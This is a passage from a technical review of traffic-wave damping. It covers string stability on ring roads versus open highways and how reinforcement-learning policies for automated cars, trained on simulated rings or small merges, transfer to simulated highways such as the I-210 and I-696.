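which holds exactly when

α + 2β ≥ 2V′

Drivers therefore damp waves if they respond strongly (large α and β) and if their preferred speed does not depend too steeply on the gap (small V′). *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2026) gives an equivalent condition for a general linear driver and a formula for the peak gain when the condition fails.

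With α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and V′ = 0.6, all per second, the left side of the condition is 1.0 and the right side is 1.2, so the condition fails. Oscillations with periods longer than about 18 seconds grow from car to car, and those with shorter periods shrink. The gain per car peaks at about 1.014, at a period of about 26 seconds. A driver would hardly notice a speed change 1.4 per cent larger than that of the car ahead, but the gains multiply. The disturbance grows to about 1.3 times its original size over 20 cars (1.014²⁰) and roughly doubles over 50.

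Each of these drivers is stable alone, in that their speed settles within seconds after a single disturbance from the car ahead. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) distinguishes this local stability from string stability, which requires disturbances to decay as they travel down a line of cars, however long. A test of one automated car behind one leader can therefore miss string instability.

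With a reaction delay, the condition α + 2β ≥ 2V′ is still necessary for string stability but no longer sufficient. The human drivers modelled by Molnár and colleagues have α = 0.1, β = 0.6, V′ = 0.7 and a delay of 0.8 seconds. By the same formulas, the delay raises their peak gain per car from about 1.002 to about 1.031, enough for a disturbance to grow by more than 80 per cent over 20 cars.

An automated car in the line can offset this growth by having a gain below 1 at the frequencies where human drivers amplify. If it halves the amplitude of a 26-second oscillation, it offsets the growth from about 50 of the drivers in the worked example. Behind those drivers, the disturbance is back to its original size and keeps growing. Molnár and colleagues prove that if human drivers are string unstable and the line behind the automated car is long enough, no controller that responds only to the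 traffic ahead can make the whole line string stable. More automated cars are then needed at intervals behind the first.

### The same drivers on a ring

On an open road, the test for a line with one automated car and N − 1 human drivers is *head-to-tail amplification*. Write Γ_A for the transfer function of the automated car. The line is string stable if every car in it is stable alone and

|Γ_A(iω) Γ(iω)ᴺ⁻¹| < 1 for every ω > 0

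A ring has no head or tail. A disturbance that passes through all N cars arrives back at the car where it started, so it has to match itself:

Γ_A(s) Γ(s)ᴺ⁻¹ = 1

Each solution s of this equation corresponds to a pattern of motion possible on the ring, and the real part of s is that pattern's growth rate. The ring is stable only if every solution has a negative real part, except s = 0, which is harmless because it shifts every car by the same distance.

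Both tests use the same product, but the ring test is easier to pass. A wave persists on a ring only if it returns at its original size and in phase, so that crest meets crest. Molnár and colleagues show that the ring's stability boundary is the special case of the open-road boundary in which the disturbance returns exactly in phase. A line of cars can therefore amplify some frequencies and still form a stable ring if the amplified waves do not return in phase.

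*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) describes a standard method for calculating the growth rate of each wave that fits a whole number of times around a ring of identical cars. For the driver in the worked example (α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and V′ = 0.6), a ring of nine cars is stable without an automated car, but a ring of ten at the same spacing is unstable because the longest wave that fits is now long enough to grow. On an open road, the same drivers amplify slow oscillations regardless of the number of cars. More wavelengths fit on a longer ring, and for an infinitely long ring of identical cars, the ring and open-road stability tests give the same result. This is one reason to train on larger rings.

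Bahavarnia and Taha measured the difference for rings that include automated cars. They simulated 12 human drivers, each slightly different, and searched for settings that would stabilise the ring. A design method based on amplification required three automated cars (20 per cent of the total), but a direct check of the growth rates showed that one (7.7 per cent) was enough. However, the ring was more fragile with one automated car than with three. Cars strayed 28 per cent further from their steady positions after a disturbance, and the smallest change to the system that could make it unstable was 92 per cent smaller.

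The settings found for the single automated car would not pass the open-road test. With those settings and the average driver in that simulation, the head-to-tail formula gives a peak gain of about 1.2. The same 13 cars would therefore amplify some disturbances by up to about a fifth if the ring were cut open and they were placed behind a leader. A reinforcement-learning policy trained only on a ring could find a similar solution. Its reward would be high because the ring is stable, and nothing in training would penalise it for amplifying disturbances that do not fit the ring. A useful check before transfer is to place the trained car in an open line, oscillate the leader's speed at a range of frequencies, and measure the last car's response.

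The ring test is easier to pass, but failing it has worse consequences. On an open road, a disturbance that passes through 22 of the example drivers grows by about 36 per cent and then leaves the group. On a 22-car ring, it keeps circulating. According to the formula for identical cars, it doubles in a little over two minutes and keeps growing until the cars nearly stop and the linear equations no longer apply.

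### Influence that returns and influence that leaves

On a ring, an automated car can slow down the car in front of it, because the effect of its braking travels around the ring. The controller in the first physical ring experiment with an automated car used this effect. According to *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), it slowed the whole ring down and then accelerated to the desired steady speed. On an open road, the cars ahead would not slow down. Molnár and colleagues point out that a car driving slower than its leader on a straight road falls behind, and the line of cars splits in two.

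The steady speed itself has a different origin on the two roads. In the Intelligent Driver Model, setting the acceleration to zero and both speeds to v gives

h = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

On a ring, the average gap is fixed, and the equation gives the uniform-flow speed, which is 4.82 metres per second for 22 cars on 260 metres. On an open road, the leader sets the speed, so an automated car has no uniform-flow speed of its own to aim for, and the equation gives the gap instead. Behind a leader at 20 metres per second, a driver settles about 24.6 metres back, however many cars follow.

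The fixed length also lets automated cars guide traffic to a higher speed, a benefit that exists only on the ring. In a numerical example in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018), automated cars made up 5 per cent of traffic and raised its speed by over 6 per cent. The paper also proved that a ring with automated cars is stabilisable but not completely controllable, meaning that the automated cars can remove waves but cannot bring about every possible state. For example, they cannot change the sum of the gaps.

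The automated car on the 260-metre ring can raise the other cars' speed by following more closely. If it shortens its gap by 3 metres, the gaps of the other 21 drivers each grow by about 14 centimetres, and their steady speed rises by about 3 per cent. On an open road, the cars behind would move up by 3 metres once and then continue at the leader's speed. A reward for average speed, like the one Wu and colleagues used, can therefore train a policy to follow closely, even though the speed gain would not carry over to an open road.

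*Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of string instability in open systems. In an *absolute instability*, a disturbance eventually spreads over the whole road. In a *convective instability*, it grows but moves away from where it began. For example, traffic near a busy on-ramp can be slow but steady, with no waves visible at the ramp, while small disturbances travel upstream and become full jams several kilometres back.

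On a ring, a disturbance that moves away eventually comes back, so even a convective instability can eventually disrupt the whole road. An automated car on the ring can remove a wave once and then keep the traffic smooth, but on a highway new waves keep arriving from ahead, where the car has no influence, and it can only weaken them before they reach the traffic behind. Most of a ring policy's training may have taken place in traffic that the policy had already calmed.

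A highway test needs a continuing source of disturbances, such as the restricted outflow in the I-210 model of Kreidieh and colleagues. Without one, existing waves leave at the upstream end and the simulated traffic becomes smooth on its own, so every policy looks good.

Automated cars can also change the type of instability. In *Modelling supported driving as an optimal control cycle* (2014), a model of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, showed absolute as well as convective instability at its default settings. Human traffic does not usually behave this way. Giving safety slightly more weight brought the model's behavior close to that of human traffic. A test on a small ring could easily miss the difference, because both kinds of disturbance come back around the ring.

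### Restoring the loop by radio

Molnár and colleagues propose to give the automated car on a highway some of the feedback that it would have on a ring. A human-driven car several places behind reports its speed by radio, and the automated car responds to it as well as to the car ahead. The cars then form a loop of influence on a straight road, a *virtual ring*. Below the speed limit, and apart from a short delay, the controller is

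acceleration = α(V(h) − v) + β(v_L − v) + β_B(v_B − v)

The new last term pulls the automated car's speed v towards v_B, the speed of the connected car behind, with strength β_B. When the car ahead brakes, the connected car has not slowed yet, so the term makes the automated car brake more gently and use up some of its gap. When the car ahead speeds up again, the connected car is still slow, so the automated car accelerates more gently too.

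Let T_F be the automated car's response to the car ahead, T_B its response to the connected car, and n the number of human drivers between the automated car and the end of the line, counting the connected car itself. The head-to-tail transfer function is

G(s) = T_F(s)Γ(s)ⁿ / (1 − T_B(s)Γ(s)ⁿ)

The denominator is zero when T_BΓⁿ = 1, which has the same form as the ring equation. The virtual ring therefore has to be stable as a loop to be useful. If the automated car responds too strongly to the car behind, the two can set off oscillations that would not otherwise occur on the road.

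In simulation, a lead car braked for 10 seconds and then accelerated for 20. With 11 human drivers behind it, the last car slowed down much more than the leader. Ordinary automated cars that responded only to the traffic ahead had to make up a quarter of the line for the last car to slow down no more than the leader. With the virtual ring, one automated car and one connected human driver ten places behind it were enough for every car to slow down less than the leader.

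Molnár and colleagues also compared the energy use with that of a single automated car without the radio link. The automated car saved 2 to 3 per cent when the connected car was at least five places behind, and the connected car saved 6 to 8 per cent when it was at least 14 places behind. However, the automated car's gap varied more than before, though it stayed well clear of a collision. The savings apply to one pattern of braking, and the energy formula assumes that cars recover no energy when they brake.

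The stability analysis is less favourable than the 12-car simulation. For a comfortable setting of α, no choice of β and β_B gave string stability once four human drivers followed the automated car. The simulation does not contradict this, because it tested only one manoeuvre, whereas string stability must hold at every frequency. The controller could keep ten human drivers string stable when it had no car ahead to follow, but that is rare in dense traffic, where waves are most common.

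A virtual ring needs at least one connected car, automated or not, at a suitable distance behind in the same lane. Molnár and colleagues expect a radio range of a few hundred metres. At about 20 metres per second, their model drivers keep gaps of about 26 metres, so a car ten places back is about 310 metres away and one 14 places back is about 430 metres away. The largest savings for the connected driver may therefore require a car near or beyond the edge of radio range.

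The proposal would not make an existing ring-trained policy valid on a highway. On a real ring, the automated car's influence returns to it through the movements of the car ahead, which the policy already observes. A virtual ring instead returns that influence as a radio message, an input the policy never had, and the automated car still cannot affect the car ahead. Molnár and colleagues designed their controller by hand. A learned version would need training with the extra input, preferably on an open road.

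### Nonlinear driving and lane changes

The stability conditions above describe small disturbances around one steady speed, and Bahavarnia and Taha state that their derivations hold only in that case. Real waves are large enough that drivers in a jam come to a complete stop.

Two of the conclusions do not depend on linear equations or any particular formula for human driving. In a single lane where each driver responds only to the car ahead, influence travels backwards however complicated that response is. On a ring, the average gap is fixed because the number of cars and the length of the road are fixed.

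The numerical thresholds are much less reliable, because V′ changes with the gap. In the model of Molnár and colleagues, it falls steadily as gaps widen. If reaction time is ignored, the modelled drivers amplify disturbances at gaps just below 28 metres and damp them at larger ones. A driver can therefore be string unstable in dense traffic but stable in lighter traffic, so a single set of values describes only one density. A ring of fixed length also tests a policy at only one average density.

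Linear equations also treat braking and accelerating symmetrically. *A Sigmoid-based car-following model to improve acceleration stability in traffic oscillation* (2023) reports simulations of an 11-car line in which, at some settings, disturbances from braking died out while those from accelerating grew, and at other settings the reverse happened. No single gain can represent such drivers, so tests with hard braking and with slow and fast recoveries should follow a frequency test that uses small, symmetrical oscillations.

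Linear analysis is more reliable when it predicts that small disturbances will grow than when it predicts that they will decay. If they grow, smooth traffic cannot last, so the limit on how many human drivers one automated car can keep stable probably holds in real traffic. But a large disturbance may still cause a jam even when small ones decay, so a linear calculation showing that a ring or a line is stable is only a first check.

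Lane changes undermine more of the theory. All the stability conditions assume a fixed order of cars, and Molnár and colleagues say that their controllers need extending to handle several lanes. When cars change lanes, the number in each lane varies, so the average gap in a lane isn't fixed even on a multi-lane ring. A car can also affect cars that are not directly behind it. For example, a slow automated car may prompt the drivers behind it to move into the next lane, where they disturb other traffic before pulling in ahead of it.

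A car that cuts in causes a large disturbance that doesn't come from the front of the line, so the head-to-tail test doesn't cover it. Cutting in also interferes with a common way of smoothing traffic, keeping a long gap to absorb changes in the leader's speed. A policy can hold that gap on a single-lane ring because no other car can enter it, but on a highway the gap attracts other drivers, and the automated car may have to brake to open it again, which starts a new wave behind it.

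## Simulation experiments from a ring road to an open highway

Two studies transferred wave-smoothing policies from a simulated ring to a simulated highway, and in both, some policies still reduced congestion. *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen, 2018) used a single-lane highway with one on-ramp. Four years later, the I-210 study by Kreidieh and colleagues used a highway with several lanes and drivers who change between them. In both studies, the researchers first built features of the highway into the ring, and the results depended heavily on which features they chose.

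### A ring built to resemble one highway

The 2018 highway is 700 metres long. Every hour, 2,000 cars try to enter at one end and another 100 join from a ramp. A real ramp would carry more traffic, but this one is there only to create steady disturbances. With human drivers alone, the merging cars set off waves that travel back towards the entrance, and only 1,604 vehicles an hour get through.

Kreidieh's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Learning Methods for Mixed Autonomy Traffic* (2022), reprints the study with its full settings. The ring was 1,400 metres around and held 50 cars, or about 36 per kilometre, roughly the density on the highway. To imitate the ramp, the simulator disturbed the car nearest to a fixed point once every 36 seconds, the rate at which cars arrived from the ramp. The policy controlled the automated cars only along a 700-metre stretch, the length of the highway. On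 the rest of the ring they behaved like the simulated human drivers.

Limiting control to this stretch let a single central policy with fixed-length lists of inputs and outputs handle the varying number of automated cars on a highway. For each automated car in the stretch, the policy received the car's own speed and the speeds and gaps of its neighbours ahead and behind, and it returned an acceleration. The program filled unused places in the lists with zeros. When every tenth car was automated, the ring had five automated cars, with two or three usually in the controlled stretch. A 700-metre highway at the same density would also hold two or three.

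The reward was the same on both roads:

r = ‖v_des‖ − ‖v_des − v‖ − 0.1 Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

The list v holds every car's speed, and v_des is a list of the same length whose entries are all 25 metres per second. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The last term penalises each automated car i whose time gap hᵢ to the car ahead is under one second. If N cars all drive at the same speed, below 25 metres per second, the first two terms come to that speed times √N. The same driving therefore earns a higher score on a ring with 50 cars than on a highway with 25 cars, so the raw drop in score between the two roads would be a poor measure of transfer.

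This design changes the topology while keeping the driver model, the density and the timing of disturbances roughly the same, so it is a fairly clean test of whether the closed loop matters. The match is incomplete, though, because a car entering from the ramp adds to the traffic, whereas the disturbance on the ring only affects a car already there.

The ring was long enough to delay the effects of an automated car's actions from travelling around the loop and back to it, but not to prevent this. At the wave speed that Sugiyama and colleagues measured on their track, a disturbance takes about four minutes to travel 1,400 metres. The policy chose an action once a second and training used a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward four minutes ahead still counted for about 78 per cent of an immediate one. Training could in principle have favoured actions that increased reward only because their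 effects came back around the loop, but random variation in 45 or more human drivers probably hid most of that effect.

### Better than human drivers before any highway training

Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen trained a policy on the ring for a set number of iterations, then continued training it on the highway. For comparison, they trained policies on the highway from a random start. They used five random seeds for each set-up. With 10 per cent of cars automated, the ring policy did better than human drivers on the highway before any training there. Further training improved it, so the ring policy served as a *warm start*, a better starting point than random settings.

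The score did not fall sharply when training moved to the highway. Kreidieh takes this as a sign that the two roads are similar enough for their policies to be partly interchangeable. The policy also beat the human baseline, which is stronger evidence because a policy that drove much like a human would also have avoided a sharp fall.

The result is weaker evidence about the size of the transfer gap. The improvement with further training suggests a gap existed, but the study compares training curves at one penetration rate and does not calculate how much of the attainable gain the ring policy retained. The baseline was also human driving, which a simple hand-written rule for smoothing waves might have beaten too.

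The experiment also did not show that training on a ring saves computer time, which is the main argument for doing it. Both roads ran in the same traffic simulator, and at the matched density the ring held about twice as many cars as the highway. A saving is likely only when the target road is much larger. For example, Kreidieh and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic on the I-210 to let congestion build up before each ten-minute test.

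### What the highway policies did at the entrance

The 2018 study also reports results at penetration rates from 2.5 to 10 per cent, but these are for policies for the highway itself, so they do not measure transfer. At 2.5 per cent, the automated cars made the waves smaller and less frequent. At 10 per cent, the waves almost disappeared, average speed nearly doubled, and throughput rose by 13 per cent over human traffic. A 13 per cent rise from 1,604 gives about 1,810 vehicles an hour, still below the 2,000 that try to enter.

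The automated cars achieved this largely by controlling the entrance. When a wave formed near the merge, those near the start of the highway slowed down or stopped and held back the traffic behind them until the jam had partly cleared. Kreidieh compares this to ramp metering, in which a traffic light limits how fast cars join a highway. The policy had no information about where the merge was. It kept the density on the highway at about 36 cars per kilometre, the same as on the ring. (The dissertation prints 0.36 cars per metre, which would leave 2.8 metres for each car, so the intended figure must be 0.036.)

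On a real road, the cars held back would form a queue upstream. In the simulation, that queue lies outside the model, so the average highway speed probably leaves out some of the delay. Throughput is more reliable because it counts the cars that get through. Kreidieh and colleagues avoided this problem in the I-210 study by making automated cars drive like humans near the upstream end, where they could otherwise have affected the inflow.

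A ring road has no entrance, so a policy trained only on one cannot learn to keep cars out. Learning to do this at the highway entrance may explain part of the ring policy's improvement after further training on the highway.

### Larger rings in four stages

Kreidieh and colleagues write that the 2018 method had limited success on highways with several lanes, where a policy also has to handle lane changes. In their follow-up, they replaced the central policy with one that each automated car runs separately. Its inputs are the car's own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front, each measured now and at four earlier times. They give the interval between measurements as 2, presumably seconds, so the 15 numbers would cover the last eight seconds. All the automated cars use the same network weights but do not communicate. Because the inputs describe only one car and its leader, the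 policy can run on a road with any number of automated cars without padding the input with zeros.

The reward, described earlier, penalised strong acceleration and any departure from the uniform-flow speed. Each training run drew a new ring length of between 250 and 360 metres per automated car. The corresponding uniform-flow speeds ranged from 5 to 10 metres per second, so a policy could not succeed by learning one fixed speed. With 5-metre cars and the published driver settings, these lengths and speeds imply about 21 cars for each automated one. The penetration rate in training was therefore close to the 5 per cent that Kreidieh and colleagues later used on the I-210.

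The plan was to train on a ring of 1,000 to 1,440 metres with four automated cars, to weaken the effect of the closed loop, but training from scratch at that size worked badly. A wave takes longer to go round a larger ring, so the result of an action appears later, and each automated car has to learn while the others are also changing their behaviour. Small differences in the starting weights then strongly affected the final policy.

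Kreidieh and colleagues solved this with a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. They trained a policy on a ring with one automated car, used it as the starting point for a ring twice as long with two, and continued in the same way to three and four. They measured success by dividing each car's speed by the uniform-flow speed and averaging over all cars and times, so steady traffic at that speed scores 1. Policies trained with the curriculum stayed close to 1 on the larger rings and scored up to 10 per cent higher than policies trained without it. The advantage was clearest when cars also entered and left the ring at random.

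### Cut-ins without a second lane

A single-lane ring has no lane changes, so Kreidieh and colleagues imitated them by making cars appear and disappear. At each time step, every car with enough room ahead had the same small chance of another car cutting in front of it. The new car appeared in the middle of the gap and travelled at the average speed of the traffic. Other cars vanished at random, as if they had moved to another lane.

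Kreidieh and colleagues trained separate policies with no lane changes and with half, the same, twice and four times the number they had counted on the I-210. The method resembles domain randomisation.

The random model is easy to build and needs no detailed data on how people change lanes. However, it leaves out drivers' attraction to long gaps in neighboring lanes. In the model, once a gap is long enough for a safe entry, making it longer does not make a cut-in more likely. A policy that opens very long gaps therefore probably faces fewer cut-ins in training than it would on a highway.

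### Results on the I-210

Kreidieh and colleagues tested the policies on a simulated one-mile section of the I-210. After the hour of warm-up, they replaced 5 per cent of the cars with automated ones and ran the simulation for another ten minutes, without training the policies further. Traffic was already congested when the automated cars were introduced, and restricted outflow at the downstream end kept producing new waves.

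Policies trained without lane changes transferred poorly. They did not keep enough distance from the car ahead to absorb waves forming further down the road, and they sometimes propagated the stop-and-go traffic they were supposed to remove. Policies trained with random lane changes removed most of the waves. Cars spent less time standing still as the rate of lane changes in training increased.

The size of the ring mattered too. Adding a second automated car produced most of the improvement, and the third and fourth added little. Kreidieh and colleagues suggest that the automated cars largely cancel the effect of the loop for each other. This is plausible because a disturbance on a ring with two automated cars has to pass the second one before it returns to the first.

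The discount factor is another possible explanation, and both may be right. The follow-up used a discount factor of 0.99 and a time step of 0.2 seconds. If the policy acted at every step, and waves moved as fast as on the track of Sugiyama and colleagues, a disturbance would return after 225 steps on a 250-metre ring and after 450 steps on a 500-metre one. A reward received when it returned would keep about 10 per cent of its value on the shorter ring and 1 per cent on the longer one. Training on the shorter ring could still give some weight to the returning disturbance, but with two automated cars the incentive was already almost gone, so a longer ring could hardly reduce it further. Varying the discount factor and the number of automated cars separately could distinguish the two explanations.

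### Less time stopped, but slower traffic

Policies trained with four times the real rate of lane changes also removed most of the waves, but they left large gaps even where traffic was flowing freely. Average speed and throughput fell. Cars spent less time stopped, however, so these policies improved on the study's main measure.

The ring-road measure depends on the uniform-flow speed, which the I-210 lacks, so Kreidieh and colleagues replaced it with the average time each car spends stopped in the highway section. Stopped time is a reasonable indicator of how long and how frequent the waves are, since cars in a severe wave come to a halt.

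Stopped time, however, ignores all delay at speeds above zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that under one policy cars stop for 20 seconds in total and otherwise average 12 metres per second, so they cover the mile in about 154 seconds. Under a second policy they never stop but average only 8 metres per second, and the trip takes about 201 seconds. The second policy ranks first on stopped time, although every trip takes 47 seconds longer. An automated car that leaves a long gap to the car ahead can produce this slow but unbroken traffic.

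The ring reward may also have encouraged the long gaps, because it penalises them only slightly. On a ring with one automated car and 20 human drivers, if the automated car adds 20 metres to its gap, each of the other gaps shrinks by 1 metre. With the driver settings used in the study, the steady speed then falls by about 1 metre per second. This lowers the reward by 0.005 per step, the same as an acceleration of only 0.22 metres per second squared. If a long gap spares the car some sharp braking when others cut in, the benefit outweighs this penalty, and the benefit grows when cut-ins are frequent.

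The same gap does more harm on a highway than the ring reward suggests. At 10 metres per second, 21 cars with normal gaps take up about 360 metres of road, and adding 20 metres lowers the number of cars that pass each hour by about 5 per cent. The ring limits how large the gap can get, because the other cars have to make room for it, but on an open road an automated car can keep falling back.

Kreidieh and colleagues warn in their published extended abstract that lane changes in training slow traffic when their rate is far from the real one. In their full paper, they conclude that a designer does not need an exact rate but should avoid a large overestimate. That advice fits the results, although a designer who looked only at stopped time would have chosen the highest rate. Reporting throughput and average travel time alongside stopped time would reveal overcautious policies, provided the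 travel time includes any wait before cars enter the section.

### How much the ring borrowed from the highway

Both studies built their rings using data from the target highway, so their results are weaker evidence about other highways. The 2018 ring matched the highway's density, the timing of its disturbances and the length of its controlled section. The later rings matched a range of densities and the rate of lane changes.

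Of these borrowed features, only the rate of lane changes was tested for errors. Kreidieh and colleagues found that the policies tolerated a wrong rate fairly well, except that they became overcautious at four times the real value. Neither study reports a similar test for density, such as training on rings much emptier or fuller than the highway. Density probably matters at least as much, because it affects whether human drivers amplify disturbances. The random ring lengths in the follow-up give its policies some protection against density errors, but only within the chosen range.

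The two roads in the follow-up also shared nearly the same simulated driver. Lee, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models, and Sparse Flow Smoothing*, describe the simulation framework behind the I-210 model. They chose the driver settings so that traffic becomes unstable near its critical density and small disturbances grow into waves over 10 to 30 seconds. Kreidieh and colleagues matched their ring to these settings, although the published standstill distance between vehicles is 1 metre in one paper and 2 metres in the other. Because driver behaviour barely changed, the I-210 test better isolates the effect of topology but is a weaker predictor of how the policy would perform in real traffic.

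In *EnduRL*, Poudel, Li and Heaslip (2023) show how much the driver model can matter even when the road stays the same. They extracted 172,000 accelerations from recordings of traffic on I-24 in Tennessee. About 68 per cent lay within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 92 per cent for the standard simulated driver. They then made the simulated drivers on a 22-car ring brake and accelerate at random moments, with the strengths and durations seen in the recordings.

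One of the controllers they tested was a learned policy that observes only its own car and the one ahead, following the design of Wu and colleagues. Among the usual simulated drivers, a single car with this policy calmed the ring in 74 seconds, while two hand-written rules took 108 and 119 seconds. With the realistic disturbances, the order changed:

| Controller of one automated car | Time to calm the ring, standard drivers (s) | Throughput with realistic disturbances (vehicles per hour) |
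|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | never | 986 |
| Learned policy, local observations | 74 | 1,060 |
| Hand-written rule FollowerStopper | 108 | 1,214 |
| Hand-written rule PI with saturation | 119 | 1,260 |

The two columns measure different things, so the table does not prove that the disturbances alone changed the order, but it does show that a fast result among well-behaved simulated drivers is a poor guide to throughput among more erratic ones. In the same tests, the learned policy's throughput fell to 654 vehicles an hour when 20 per cent of the cars were automated and to 280 at 60 per cent, far below human traffic. At those shares, the automated cars drove directly behind one another. A policy designed for a single automated car may never have been trained on this arrangement, so the realistic disturbances may not be the main cause of the drop.

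Poudel and colleagues also simulated an open road that narrows from eight lanes to two, using policies for that road. Where the lanes merged, cars often had to brake again for others cutting in, just after an automated car had steadied their flow. This supports the decision to include cut-ins in training on the ring.

### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Both ring-to-highway studies come from the same group at the University of California, Berkeley. Kreidieh and Bayen worked on both studies, which used the group's own software and the same training algorithm. An error or a lucky choice in that software could affect both results, so a replication with another simulator would be more informative than another study from the same group. No other group seems to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026.

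In the closest recent work, *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) trained 15 to 25 automated cars only on a 220-metre ring road, with no human drivers. All the cars had the same reward, but each learned its own policy. In the fastest arrangement that also withstood disturbances, one car kept a long gap and absorbed the waves, while the others followed each other closely.

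The mathematics of the ring explains why this arrangement works. Let Tₙ be the time gap of car n, which is its distance to the car ahead, without the car's own length, divided by its speed. The gaps have to add up to the free road on the ring, so the common speed is

v = free road / (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N)

In the simplest version of the model, long waves die out only if the sum of the squares of the cars' time gaps, T₁² + T₂² + … + T_N², reaches a fixed threshold. The best arrangement reaches it with a small total gap by giving the extra time gap to one car. Suppose 20 cars with gaps of 1 second each just meet a threshold of 20. If 19 of them can safely follow at 0.8 seconds, their squares add up to 12.16, and the last car needs a gap of 2.8 seconds. The total gap falls from 20 to 18 seconds, and everyone drives about 11 per cent faster.

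On an open road the car at the front sets the speed, so this gain would not make traffic faster, although the line of cars would take up less road. Korbmacher and colleagues also expect cars from neighbouring lanes to cut into the long gap and create new disturbances, and they propose sharing the task among several cars with shorter gaps. They leave comparisons on open roads to future work. When their simulations started from a jam, the smallest gap between cars was shorter with the new arrangement than with equal time gaps, for example 1.3 metres instead of 1.9, which is a risk that average speed does not measure.

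*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a different driving task. When a policy trained at an intersection was tested on a highway merge, the car left the road within the first few steps of every run. The paper attributes this to low-level driving commands that did not suit the new road layout. The ring policies had an easier task in this respect, because they choose only an acceleration and the simulator keeps the car in its lane. Their success on the highway does not extend to policies that also have to steer.

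Ring policies can now be tested in a more demanding simulation. *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) criticises research on stop-and-go waves for relying on ring roads, abstract road shapes and synthetic traffic, and presents a simulation of one mile of the I-24 that uses recorded vehicle movements. Testing a ring policy there would replace some of the modelled driving with recorded behaviour. However, recorded cars cannot react to the automated car, so the test could more easily show how the policy handles real waves from ahead than how human drivers behind it would respond.

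## Simulation experiments from one road layout to another

Transferring a policy between two open roads leaves fewer possible causes for a loss of performance than transferring it from a ring to a highway, because cars enter and leave both open roads. Researchers have simulated such transfers from a short merge to a long highway, from one ramp to two, and from an intersection to a highway merge.

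### A window around the merge

Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, trained a policy on a small merge and used it, without further training, on a model of I-696, a Michigan highway. The small road runs for 600 metres before the merge and 100 metres after it. Every hour, 2,000 cars try to enter on the highway, a tenth of them automated, and another 200 try to enter from a ramp. The I-696 model has the same inflows and is also single-lane, but it runs for 3.1 kilometres before the merge and 5.1 kilometres after it, and holds hundreds of cars instead of tens.

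One central network controls up to five automated cars. For each car, it receives the same five numbers as in the 2018 ring study, for a total of 25 inputs, and it has five outputs. The whole I-696 model can hold about 30 automated cars. Controlling them all would require 150 inputs and 30 outputs, so this network is too small.

Cui and colleagues therefore drew a window around the I-696 merge, with road segments about as long as those of the small merge. The policy controlled the automated cars inside the window, and outside it they behaved like human drivers. (Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen had limited control to one stretch of their ring in a similar way.)

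Inside the window, the policy receives nearly the same inputs as on the small merge, because they describe only speeds and gaps, not the length of the road. The ramp joins at a similar distance from the upstream edge, the same number of cars arrive per hour, and the human-driven cars follow the same formula. The remaining differences are mostly at the window's edges. Cars drive about 2.5 kilometres before reaching the window, instead of appearing at its edge, and travel another 5 kilometres after leaving it. The policy therefore had to handle the effects of the new geometry on traffic inside the window, but it did not control cars on most of the new road.

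Cui and colleagues compared two rewards. The outflow reward counts the cars that leave the observed part of the road. The other, which they took from an earlier benchmark built with Flow, favours speeds near a target and penalises short gaps, much like the reward in the 2018 ring study. They ran each controller 100 times for 1,000 simulated seconds:

| Controller on the I-696 model | Reward | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
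|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | none | 937 | 2,185 | 16.27 |
| Small-merge policy in the window | Outflow | 1,017 | 2,171 | 17.05 |
| Small-merge policy in the window | Flow benchmark | 928 | 2,182 | 16.09 |
| Trained from scratch in the window | Outflow | 1,013 | 2,179 | 16.99 |
| Trained from scratch in the window | Flow benchmark | 923 | 2,181 | 15.98 |
| Trained from scratch on the whole road | Outflow | 367 | 562 | 19.57 |
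| Trained from scratch on the whole road | Flow benchmark | 638 | 1,165 | 14.95 |

With the outflow reward, the transferred policy raised outflow by 8.6 per cent over human traffic. A policy trained in the I-696 window from the start did about equally well, so the transferred policy retained all of the attainable gain, within the limits of measurement. Cui and colleagues report a p-value of 0.141 for the difference between the two. (Their printed error bounds imply a value nearer 0.5, which leads to the same conclusion.)

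Training the transferred policy on the small merge took about 80 per cent less time than the same number of iterations takes on the I-696 model, because the I-696 model runs much more slowly.

The 8.6 per cent gain may not last. At the average speed of human traffic, a car needs about 505 seconds, half of each run, to drive the whole road. Cui and colleagues say this long journey is why outflow is only about half that of the small merge. Part of the improvement may come from cars reaching the end sooner, and longer runs would show how much remains. The error bounds cover only variation in traffic, because they tested only the best of three trained policies for each set-up.

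### Why training on the whole road failed

Policies trained to control automated cars along the whole I-696 did far worse than human drivers. Cui and colleagues say this is because there are many more combinations of inputs and actions to explore, most cars that affect the reward are far from the merge, and the reward arrives long after the action that produced it.

The delay alone is severe. At the average speed of human traffic, a car takes a little over five minutes to get from the merge to the end of the road. With the discount factor of 0.99 and half-second time step used in training, a reward five minutes ahead keeps about 0.2 per cent of its value. On the small merge, a car leaves about six seconds after the ramp, so the reward keeps nearly 90 per cent. A window also shortens the delay if the reward counts cars as they leave the window.

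The whole-road policy with the outflow reward let in only 562 cars an hour, about a quarter of those trying to enter. The cars that got in drove faster than under any other controller, so the policy would have ranked first on average speed alone. On the small merge, Cui and colleagues trained another policy directly for average speed. That policy held cars back at the entrance, much as the 2018 highway policies did, which raised the average speed from 7.27 to 19.34 metres per second but left outflow 11 per cent below that of human traffic.

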